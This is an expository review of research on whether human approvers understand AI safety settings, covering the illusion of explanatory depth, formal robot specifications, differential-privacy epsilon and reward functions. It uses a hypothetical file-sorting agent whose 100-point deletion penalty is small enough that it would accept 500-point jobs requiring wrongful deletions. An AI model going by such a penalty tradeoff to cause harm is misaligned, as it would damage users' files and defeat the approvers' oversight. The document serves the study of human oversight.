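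For safety settings, the harder question is whether an approver who understands a bad setting will refuse it. To answer it, a trial would have to offer people a setting they should refuse, such as a penalty of 100 for an agent that is about to receive many 500-point jobs. If teach-back works as a safeguard, approvers who received it should refuse to sign more often than those who did not.

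## Laboratory experiments on people who overrate their own understanding

Approvers can feel sure that they understand a safety setting when they do not. Psychologists have studied this kind of false confidence mostly with everyday objects. For example, people often believe they can explain how a zipper works until they try and can't say what makes the teeth lock together. This tendency to overestimate how well one can explain the way something works is called the illusion of explanatory depth.

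Rozenblit and Keil described the illusion in 2002, using a procedure that other researchers have since adapted many times. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, it went as follows:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next.
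4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. The main result is therefore a difference between two self-ratings, which shows that people lost confidence but doesn't measure how much they knew.

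### Facts, procedures and mechanisms

The drop was largest for causal mechanisms, much smaller for facts (such as national capitals) and stories (such as movie plots), and absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that people can easily tell what a complete answer to a factual question looks like, but not what a complete explanation of a lock would include. People also get much more practice recalling facts than explaining mechanisms.

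A safety setting can involve facts, procedures and a mechanism. For the file-sorting agent, one fact is that it loses 100 points for a wrongful deletion, one procedure is what staff must do within 30 minutes of an alert, and the mechanism is how the penalty combines with the rewards to shape the agent's behaviour. If the laboratory pattern carries over, approvers will judge fairly well whether they know the size of the penalty or the procedure, but will overrate how well they understand what the penalty will make the agent do.

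People who have learned to calculate a penalty's indifference point may notice more easily when they don't understand the penalty than when they don't understand a zipper, because the calculation, like a procedure, gives them a definite answer to aim for.

Part of the illusion may come from how the question is worded. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people first rate how well they know what an object is for, and rate how well they know its workings only after trying to explain it. They had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 objects and then explain two, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some rated their general understanding, as in the original experiments, while others rated how deeply they understood the objects' "physical-mechanical workings".

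The more specific wording made the drop significantly smaller for the zipper and eliminated it for the air pump. Everyday speech encourages people to confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions rather than an explanation of short-range radio.

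A board member asked "Do you understand this penalty?" could likewise take the question to mean "Do you know what it is for?" and truthfully answer yes. A company would probably get a more accurate answer by asking, "Could you work out which jobs the agent would still do if they required a wrongful deletion?" The answer would still be a self-rating, though, and having the board member work out whether the agent would do one such job would take little longer.

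### How much of the drop comes from explaining

Researchers have usually assumed that explaining a topic lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it exposes gaps in what they know about that particular topic. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Participants rated their understanding of six topics, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The topics in the first two experiments were all devices, and the third added natural phenomena and economic questions.

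| Experiment | What participants did between ratings | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the topic they were rating | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Explained a different topic | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Explained the topic they were rating | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Explained a different topic | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Copied text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
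| 3 | Explained the topic they were rating | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Explained a different topic | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Copied text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood helicopters. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell at least as much for topics they had not explained as for the one they had, although Meyers and colleagues caution that this varied by topic. Explaining did not cause all of the drop, because ratings also fell among people who only copied text. In the third experiment, explaining a topic lowered its rating by only 0.06 points more than copying did.

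These results are somewhat uncertain, partly because earlier experiments with comparison groups had usually found no drop in those groups. The groups that explained something were also smaller at the end than the groups that copied text, which suggests that more people gave up on the harder task. Those who stayed may have been unusually reflective.

Clearer instructions did not remove the drop in ratings either. From the second experiment on, Meyers and colleagues told participants to rate their understanding by whether they could describe every step in order. Participants' first ratings of the same six devices were about half a point lower than in the first experiment, which fits Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's finding. Ratings still fell after participants tried to explain the devices.

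A fall in an approver's confidence is therefore a poor sign of what they have misunderstood. Suppose a board member rates their understanding of the file-deletion penalty at 6, explains it to an engineer, and then rates it at 4. The board member may have discovered a gap, or may just feel less knowledgeable in general, as people did after trying to explain a helicopter. The engineer can find out which by judging the explanation itself.

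### Political policies and the failed replications

Explaining would do little to protect anyone from a bad setting if it only made people more modest about their knowledge. It would help more if it also made them reconsider their decisions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported that explaining did make people reconsider their political opinions.

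In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then explained how two of the policies would work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7, and their opinions became slightly more moderate. The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the middle of a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor", so scores could range from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average score fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

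Those people might have felt obliged to moderate their opinions after giving a poor explanation. Fernbach and colleagues therefore asked the other 111 participants for their opinions only after they had explained the policies. This group's average extremity was 1.19, also significantly lower than 1.41.

A second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for supporting or opposing it. As before, explaining a policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding and made their opinions more moderate. Listing reasons lowered the ratings only slightly, mainly among people who couldn't think of any reason, and did not make opinions more moderate. A reason can appeal to a value or a feeling, so people can give one without knowing how the policy works. In a third experiment, people who explained policies donated less to political groups that campaigned on those policies.

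Later researchers could not reproduce the effect on opinions. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists two replication attempts in its online entry on the study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, and classifies both as failures. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three experiments with a total of 1,054 people. Participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their opinions were no more moderate.

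The second attempt, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), found the opposite of the original result. Citizens who had set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme opinions. *I Know That I Know Nothing* tested for a related benefit. Its initial experiment, with 296 participants, found no evidence that exposing the illusion weakens people's prejudice against those who seem to disagree with them.

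Asking people to explain something therefore seems to lower their confidence much more reliably than it changes their decisions. A company that asks approvers to explain a penalty can expect some of them to feel less sure of it, but shouldn't count on them to vote more cautiously. If an approver's explanation is wrong, someone still has to correct it before the approver signs.

Political opinions may be a particularly hard test, because people's values and party loyalties support those opinions regardless of how well they understand how a policy works. Few people have strong feelings about whether a penalty should be 100 or 1,000, so an approver might change position more readily. But an executive who has promised customers a release date has a strong motive not to.

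Explaining might also make approvers more willing to follow advice. Meyers and colleagues describe their earlier work on economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the American economy. After failing to explain an issue, people revised their opinions more when told that a consensus came from professional economists than when told that it came from members of the public. This also happened after they tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. For a director, this could have a drawback as well as a benefit, since deferring to the safety team means missing its mistakes.

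The wording of the request matters too. Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce an older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after justifying them. Many approval forms ask for a justification, and a board member could write that customers must not lose files. That is a good reason to have a penalty, but the board member could give it without realising that a 500-point job outweighs the penalty. Writing it might even make the board member more committed to a penalty that is too low.

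### Knowledge that belongs to colleagues and tools

Approvers usually work with people who understand the setting better than they do, which may make the approvers overestimate their own knowledge. One explanation Meyers and colleagues mention for the illusion is that people confuse access to knowledge with having it, for instance because they carry a phone that can look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

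Having an engineer nearby could have the same effect on a director. A company could test what directors themselves know by having them answer questions without the engineer's help.

Engineers can have the illusion too. *Understanding, fast and shallow* says that researchers have reported it in experts as well as novices. A philosophical essay, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), argues that scientists may also mistake a sense of understanding for actual understanding. More direct evidence comes from a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took charts explaining a model at face value and failed to use them to find problems with the data or the model. People who read formal specifications of a machine's behaviour can be overconfident as well.

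### Explanations of an AI model's predictions

The experiments most like an approver's briefing gave people explanations of an AI model and then tested their understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants acted as private lenders on a website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees, each of which sorts applicants through a series of questions, so nobody could work out how it reached an estimate just by reading it.

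The explanations showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Each estimate started from 32%, the share of borrowers in the data who had defaulted. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by seven percentage points. Participants could load more requests and invent borrowers to see how the estimate changed.

Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. After exploring the explanations, they described in 50 to 100 words how the model worked. They then answered eight questions, most of which asked them to predict the model's estimate for a new borrower, and finally saw their results. They rated their understanding after each stage.

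| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the estimates without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Described how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answered the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, participants answered only 2.85 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with about 1.86 expected from guessing. A rating of 4 was supposed to mean that someone understood the relative importance of each kind of information, so most participants began with more confidence than their answers justified.

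Describing the model significantly lowered ratings only in the group with a moderator. This group spent almost 11 minutes on the description, while the online group spent less than seven. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining makes people more realistic only if they are willing to put in the effort. The groups also came from different recruitment sources (a university mailing list and a paid research website), so the moderator may not account for the whole difference. Even so, a company that emails its approvers a form should expect less careful reflection than one that arranges a conversation.

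Answering the questions did not make either group less confident. Online participants lowered their ratings by about one point when they saw how many answers they had got wrong. This drop was roughly five times that of the people who copied text in the second experiment by Meyers and colleagues, so repeated rating alone is unlikely to explain it. An approver who takes a test but never sees the results could therefore remain as overconfident as before.

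The study also tested participants only at the end, so it can't show how much the explanations improved their ability to predict the model. The explanations did make online participants feel they understood the model better, raising their average rating from 4.33 to 4.75. Rong and colleagues found that few studies of AI explanations with human participants drew on psychology, which may be one reason researchers seldom look for the illusion.

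Six participants thought aloud while they worked, and their comments show how the errors arose. They looked for striking cases and built rules from them. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which left out the effect of other information such as gender. Some assumed that an effect must always run in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not. An approver who sees three examples of an agent declining a risky job could likewise wrongly conclude that it declines risky jobs in general.

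### What clear explanations leave out

A reader can understand every sentence of an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people online, using two simple kinds of model and four kinds of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a map of where its decisions change, a ranking of which information matters most, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision.

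For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and another about something it left unspecified. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that a higher income would have led to approval. This doesn't mean that income matters most to the model, although a reader could easily think so.

Participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation conveyed than what it left out. They most often read too much into theezplanations they understood best, the map and the ranking. Participants who correctly identified what an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who did not, but when the explanation left something unspecified, those who wrongly filled the gap were more confident than those who noticed it.

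Safety briefings give approvers many chances to make this mistake. A sentence such as "The agent loses 100 points for each wrongful deletion" is clear, accurate and easy to remember, but approvers cannot work out from it how many files the agent will delete. A comprehension check could include that question, with "The briefing does not give enough information to tell" as one of the answers. An approver who confidently picked a number would reveal a misunderstanding that questions about the briefing's contents would miss.

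Xuan and colleagues used explanations that accurately described simple models, so the errors cannot be due to false information or a hidden mechanism. A more accurate briefing would therefore not necessarily prevent such errors. Stating plainly what the briefing leaves open would probably help more, although the study did not test this.

### Summaries written by language models

An approver may ask a language model to summarise a long risk report. The experiments on explanations suggest that a good summary could raise the approver's confidence in their understanding more than it improves the understanding itself. People overrate what they have learned from explanations that seem simple, and they read more into the explanations they find easiest to follow. Both problems can occur even when the summary is accurate, so better models would not automatically solve them.

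According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners also seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains a subject to them. They wrongly assume that if they understand what happens, they also understand the mechanism. Chromik and colleagues warn of a similar "easiness effect", citing research in which popular accounts of science led lay readers to underrate how much they depended on experts.

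*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that these illusions will grow as AI systems supply information more seamlessly. It suggests that readers may trust a source to know more than it does, or mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The paper does not test this prediction on people reading AI-written summaries. Summaries could also improve comprehension, since the medium-length consent form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial worked better than the long one. A director may well learn more from an accurate three-page summary than from giving up on page 20 of the full report.

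A company could randomly assign some employees to read the full chapter on a risk and others to read an AI-written summary, then ask both groups how well they understood the risk and what the safety setting would do in several new cases. If the summary's readers were more confident but predicted no better, the company would know not to treat its directors' confidence as evidence that they understand. Some questions should depend on details the summary left out, because a test based only on the summary would not show what its readers missed.

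## Experiments that test people on machine specifications and parameters

An approver has to judge a machine's rules or numbers, which tests about consent forms or zippers don't require. Several research teams have tested this kind of judgement using logical rules for robots, a parameter that controls privacy, and the reward functions that AI agents learn from.

### Judging whether a rule keeps a robot safe

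A formal specification is a set of rules written in a logic precise enough for a computer to check. A program can confirm that a robot's plans obey the specification, but a person still has to judge whether obeying it would give the robot's users what they want. Engineers call this validation, and a person approving an AI safety setting makes a similar judgement.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to validate logical rules for a game of capture the flag played by robots on a grid. Most participants came from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods, the branch of engineering that uses this kind of logic. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, the blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved.

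A specification was sound only if every plan that obeyed it won the game. Participants could answer that it was sound, that it was flawed because no plan could obey it, or that it was flawed because a plan could obey it and still lose.

Suppose a rule requires the robot to stay at least two squares from the red player at all times and to reach the flag within 20 steps. Both conditions are sensible, but the rule is flawed because it never requires the robot to take the flag home. A robot that did so could satisfy the rule, but so could one that reached the flag and stayed there, which would not win.

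Participants in the experiment were right 45% of the time. Half of the rules were sound, so someone who called every rule sound without reading them would have scored about 50%.

Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low score. Participants still tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to have the meaning of the symbols spelled out.

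Siu and colleagues quote a rule from the research literature that suggests why translation into plain English might not be enough. Translated, the rule requires that three measurements, *z*, *v* and *y*, behave in one of two ways: either *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491 and *v* stays at 3.31 or above from time 473 to time 490, or *z* reaches 1.69 at some point from time 470 to time 491 and *y* drops below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491. Each phrase is ordinary English, but a reader still has to work out which combinations the rule permits.

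Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation in participants' rankings. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists in formal methods do not usually check rules by hand. They suggest that experience of breaking rules, as in auditing or quality assurance, might be more useful than experience of writing them, but they did not test auditors.

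Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, so the researchers could examine calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Average confidence was less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Participants who knew formal methods were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If approvers are like them, a company could not tell which settings need a second look by asking its experts how sure they were.

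Researchers had largely assumed that people can understand such rules. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but their own authors.

### The tendency to call a rule sound

Participants' answers were mostly correct for sound rules but mostly wrong for rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues use the term "affirmation bias" for this tendency to judge specifications sound. An approver with this bias would approve most good settings but also many bad ones.

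Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In the flag example, it is easy to imagine a robot that takes the flag home and obeys the rule. An approver could make the same mistake with the file-deletion penalty by picturing an agent that turns down a 10-point job because of the 100-point penalty, then approving the setting without considering whether the agent would accept a 500-point job.

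The scoring may have exaggerated the bias. Participants who noticed that a rule was flawed but picked the wrong one of the two reasons got no credit, and that could happen only with flawed rules. A later experiment with just two possible answers found no significant difference in accuracy between sound and flawed rules.

### Practice with examples

That experiment was a follow-up, reported in *STL* by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), including Siu. It tested whether people would judge rules better if they first had to work out examples of what each rule allowed.

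The game was simpler, with one robot that had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. For each of ten rules, participants decided whether the robot would always win or could lose. Of the 55 people who completed the experiment, the researchers excluded eight who seemed to have given up and separately analysed the answers of four who thought aloud.

One group only judged the rules. The other groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They could call a rule sound only after drawing three paths that followed it and won, or flawed only after drawing one that followed it and lost. For one of these groups, software also rejected any path that broke the rule.

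| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths first | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths first and had them checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Practice roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their judgement.

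Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 45% in the earlier experiment. Part of the gap arises because this experiment had two possible answers per question and the earlier one had three. If people guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, they knew about 30% of the answers in this experiment and about 18% in the earlier one. Real guesses are not random, so these figures are rough.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew broke the rule they were supposed to obey, so some participants had misread the rule. But when a rule was flawed, people who wrongly called it sound were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that obeyed it. People who made this mistake could follow the rule and still miss what else it allowed. The task itself may explain some of this, since a path that obeys a rule and wins is probably easier to find than one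 that obeys it and loses.

One participant described a more promising approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This participant was looking for a way to lose while following the rules, which is how one would find the flaw in the flag example. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for ways to lose within the rules, or having software find them and show them to the person judging the rule.

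Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, since no group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong. Participants with more experience in science and engineering were generally more confident, and this link was stronger for their wrong answers (a correlation of 0.53) than for their right ones (0.32). A technically trained approver may therefore sound sure for reasons that have little to do with the setting.

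### How far the result applies to teach-back

Drawing a path is similar to teach-back because people have to produce something of their own that someone else can check. Hurley and colleagues' result doesn't show that teach-back fails, though, partly because the experiment was small. With about 15 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16 for people who drew paths and had them checked. In the trial of 575 surgical patients, repeat-back raised scores by only about 3 points, and a study as small as Hurley and colleagues' would almost certainly have missed an effect that size.

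The software also corrected people differently from a clinician using teach-back, who listens for a mistaken conclusion and explains why it is wrong. It checked whether a path obeyed the rule but did not address the participant's verdict. Someone who drew three valid winning paths for a flawed rule had each one approved and could move on with the same misunderstanding. An engineer talking to that person could have asked whether any other valid path would lose.

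The questions were also harder. Patients in the teach-back trials mostly had to answer questions about information they had been given, while Hurley and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a rule was good enough without being told the answer. This is a reason to choose questions for approvers carefully. A board member who can give three correct examples of the file agent avoiding a deletion has explained part of what the penalty does, but has not shown that they could spot the job for which the penalty is too small.

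All of the practice took place in one session. Courses that teach through this kind of activity often last a semester or longer, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that benefits might appear only after that much time. An approver who works with the same kind of setting for years might improve in a way that a 40-minute experiment cannot detect.

### Mistakes that trained people keep making

Validation is hard partly because people misread individual words in a rule. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these misreadings after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though some listeners knew the language.

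They then tested students in three successive years of a university logic course, and 29 researchers who had used or studied the language. In the later rounds, participants judged whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a rule, put rules into English, and turned English sentences into rules. The table shows how often the answers were wrong. The top row is based only on errors that could be traced to a specific misunderstanding, so it may leave out a few others.

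| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one sequence obeys a rule | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Put a rule into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Turn an English sentence into a rule | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The researchers did better than the students on every task, but still wrote more than a quarter of the rules incorrectly. Each researcher answered only a few questions, so their percentages are less certain than those for the 57 students tested in 2021.

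Some mistakes recurred in every group, often because of the word "until". In this logic, "red stays on until green comes on" guarantees that green will eventually come on. About half of the 2021 students, nine of the eleven students in 2022 and two of the researchers read the rule as allowing red to stay on forever. A safety team could make the same error with "the agent stays paused until a reviewer approves". The team might mean that the agent stays paused if nobody approves, but the formal rule requires that somebody eventually approves.

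The most common mistake in writing rules was leaving out "always". Without that word, a rule applies only at the moment the agent starts. For example, "If the alarm sounds, the agent pauses" would cover an alarm that sounds as the agent starts but not one that sounds later. Listeners supply the missing word themselves in conversation, so a colleague who read the rule might well overlook the omission too.

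Better names can prevent some errors. The students in 2021 used a version of the language in which "after" referred only to the next moment, and the word's everyday meaning misled some of them. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" the following year, and their results suggest that this helped. Changing a misleading word may therefore help more than translating a whole rule into English, which made no significant difference in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

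Earlier work on Z, another specification language, found similar problems. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter in which computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a rule mentioned things from the real world, as many safety settings do. In another study of Z, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students in a specification course correctly interpreted symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. As with the file-deletion penalty, the students were better at understanding the notation than at working out what followed from it.

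Greenman and colleagues' data also give some evidence of affirmation bias. Their questions about sequences took only yes or no answers, so nobody could lose credit by giving the wrong reason. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that, in one group, right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for sequences that obeyed the rule but not for sequences that broke it. This effect is weaker than the bias in the capture-the-flag experiment, but in the same direction.

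Judging one sequence is also much easier than the approver's task. People who knew the logic could usually tell whether a given sequence obeyed a rule, but to validate the rule, they would have to consider every sequence it permits, including those nobody has thought to describe.

### Epsilon, a parameter for privacy

Many safety settings are numbers rather than rules. The one researchers have most often tried to explain to the public is probably epsilon (*ε*), which sets the strength of differential privacy. Organisations use this technique to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member, as the US Census Bureau did with the 2020 census. It adds random noise to the results, and a smaller *ε* means more noise and stronger protection.

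The definition compares two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one person's entry. For every set of possible results *S*, the program *A* that produces the statistics must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

Including one person's data can make any result at most *e*^*ε* times as likely as it would be without that person. If *ε* is about 1.1, *e*^*ε* is 3, so a result that would have a 10% chance of appearing without someone's data has at most a 30% chance with it. The inequality also holds with the databases swapped, so the chance with that person's data is at least about 3.3%.

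Like the coefficient *β* in language model training, *ε* has an exponential effect. The factor is about 7.4 when *ε* is 2 and about 55 when *ε* is 4. Somebody who approved the change from 2 to 4 believing it doubled the risk would be badly mistaken.

### Explaining epsilon with odds or with examples

In *What Are the Chances?* (2023), Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways of explaining *ε* on 963 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined that their company was asking everyone on their team whether they felt supported by their manager. In this scenario, they wanted to answer no, but the manager might retaliate. The manager would see only the total number of "no" answers, with noise added, and already knew that everyone else would answer yes.

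The true total was therefore either 0 or 1, and the manager's best strategy was to suspect the employee whenever the published figure was above 0.5. With the type of noise in the study, the chance that a true total of 0 produces a published figure above 0.5 is ½ × *e*^(−*ε*/2). For an *ε* of 2, that is about 18%, while a true total of 1 produces a figure above 0.5 about 82% of the time. The table gives the odds for each value of *ε* in the study.

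| *ε* | Reports out of 100 that lead the manager to suspect an employee who did not answer no | The same for an employee who did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

One group of participants read the two figures for one value of *ε* in a sentence, and a second group read the sentence and also saw the figures as a grid of icons. A third group instead saw sample reports, with five figures that the manager might receive if the employee answered no and five that the manager might receive otherwise. Of the two comparison groups, one learned that the company would use a privacy method but not how strong it was, and the other had no privacy protection.

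The researchers measured objective comprehension by asking whether the manager was more likely to suspect employees who answered no, and whether the manager was more than twice as likely to do so. On average, people who read the odds answered 0.57 more of the two questions correctly than people who saw sample reports. With icons, the difference was 0.71. People who saw sample reports also scored lower than the group without privacy protection, though that group's situation was simpler.

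This result is a reason to be careful with concrete examples, which are popular in briefings. Five noisy figures give a poor idea of how often something happens. One participant who saw them asked for the chance that the manager would get a higher number, which the odds would have provided.

Participants did not necessarily learn what *ε* is from the odds. They could look back at the explanation, and someone who saw 61 and 39 could answer both questions by comparing the two numbers. Nanayakkara and colleagues had already translated the parameter into its consequences, which may be the most useful part for an approver. A board member who learns that a penalty of 100 allows one harm in every 100 one-point tasks can judge whether this is acceptable without knowing how to calculate an indifference point. But the board member then relies on someone else to have done the calculation correctly and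 for the right tasks.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding barely reflected these differences. People who received the odds felt they understood the privacy protection somewhat better than people who saw sample reports did. But none of the explanations of *ε* produced significantly higher ratings than the description that left out how strong the protection was, so people who read that description evidently did not feel they were missing much.

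Men and people with stronger internet skills were more confident that they understood the protection, but neither group did significantly better on the questions. People with better numeracy scored higher but were not significantly more confident. A committee that defers to its most confident member could easily end up following someone who understands the settings less well than others do.

Each increase of 1 in *ε*, which means weaker protection, lowered the odds that participants would share their honest opinion by about 19%. In the trials of medical consent, better comprehension rarely changed what people chose, but those trials offered everyone a reasonable option, whereas here the level of protection varied. The drop in willingness to share is modest evidence that approvers who see the consequences of a setting will be more reluctant to sign a bad one, although these participants were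 only imagining the choice.

People who saw the sample reports were the most willing to share their opinion, even though they understood the risk least well. Their odds of sharing were nearly four times as high as those of people who had no information about the strength of the protection. A company that judged its briefings by how readily approvers agreed might therefore choose the one that explained the risk least well.

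### A second test of epsilon

University students did poorly on similar questions. In *From Theory to Comprehension*, Nuñez von Voigt, Mehner and Tschorsch (2024) tested 90 students in Berlin, most of them studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In their scenario, a school let parents query a database of pupils' answers about drug use, with *ε* at about 1.1.

Each student read one of three explanations. The first used the definition, under which one person's data can make a result up to three times as likely. The second used the risk of exposure, which is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*ε*)), or 75%, in the worst case, where a parent knows everything except one pupil's yes-or-no answer. The third described a procedure that stores each true answer with 75% probability and a false one otherwise.

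| Explanation | Felt understanding, from 0 to 1 | Objective comprehension, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Risk of exposure | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Chance of storing the true answer | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The students' objective scores were about what guessing would produce, and none of the 90 answered all four questions correctly. The same students scored about 0.75 on questions about an older, simpler privacy method that hides each person in a group of at least four, so they could evidently answer questions of this type.

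Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues conclude that the two explanations based on probabilities improve comprehension. The results clearly support this for how well students thought they understood, where the choice of explanation had a significant effect. The differences in their actual scores were not significant and could be due to chance. The study may have been too small to detect a real benefit, particularly as only 93 of the 249 people who started it answered all the comprehension questions.

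A percentage can also mislead without a comparison. With two possible answers, a parent who learns nothing from the database already has a 50% chance of guessing right, so the 75% is a rise of 25 points. Nanayakkara and colleagues gave participants both figures, which may be one reason their explanations worked better. But the two studies used different questions and different people, so comparing them doesn't show which format is best.

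### Understanding a reward function

A few experiments have tested how well people understand reward functions, which are where penalty parameters appear. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining simple and complex versions of a robot's reward function. The more features (things it rewards or penalises) the function had, the less people understood it and the harder they had to work.

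Giving people the reward function directly was effective at every level of complexity. This is encouraging for the file agent, whose reward function has only two features. But full or nearly full information increased the workload. In complex cases, summaries that grouped the details reduced the workload and supported understanding better than any other method except giving the reward function directly. Someone approving a large training configuration might do best with a summary of the groups and the exact numbers for the parts that affect safety.

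Showing people how rewards affect an agent's individual decisions can also help. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports an experiment with 124 people who had no background in AI. Each person saw the rewards behind an agent's choices, a map of what the agent was paying attention to, both, or neither. Those who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw neither, and those who saw only the rewards best understood some subtler features of its behaviour. No explanation was best in every situation, and people in the same group differed widely.

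Specialists need help too. In Muslimani and colleagues' small study, specialists who had no score to guide them chose between two reward functions about as accurately as Hurley and colleagues' participants, mostly novices, judged rules. The score helped the specialists far more than drawing paths helped the novices, probably because a program had already checked each reward function against examples that a person had ranked.

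Understanding a reward function can also make it easier to correct. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) considers robots that try to infer what a person wants. If the person can see where the robot's reward function is wrong, they can teach the robot more efficiently. Similarly, an approver who can name the job for which a penalty is too small gives engineers a specific case, which is easier to fix than a general feeling of unease.

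### Asking about cases instead of formulas

If people judge single cases better than whole rules, it may be better to show them only cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a program that works out a rule from a person's verdicts on examples. The program keeps a list of all the rules that fit the verdicts so far, picks two that classify some sequence of events differently, and asks the person whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one rule.

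In one example, a user wants a delivery robot to drop off each object before it picks up another. The program's candidate rules include a looser one, which only requires that every pickup be followed by some later delivery. To test that rule, the program presents the user with a sequence of two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The user rejects the sequence, which rules out the looser rule. The program found the right rule after 16 such questions when it also had a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without the hint.

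The program found all 36 target rules when it compared every remaining candidate. On average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond the ten examples it started with, even though it sometimes had to choose among millions of rules.

Roy and Huang tested the program with a simulated user who always judged the examples correctly. Greenman and colleagues' students misjudged about one in eight single sequences, although they had the rule in front of them. A wrong verdict would make the program discard the rule the user wanted. Real users know what they want and might find the task easier, or might give inconsistent answers about cases they had never considered.

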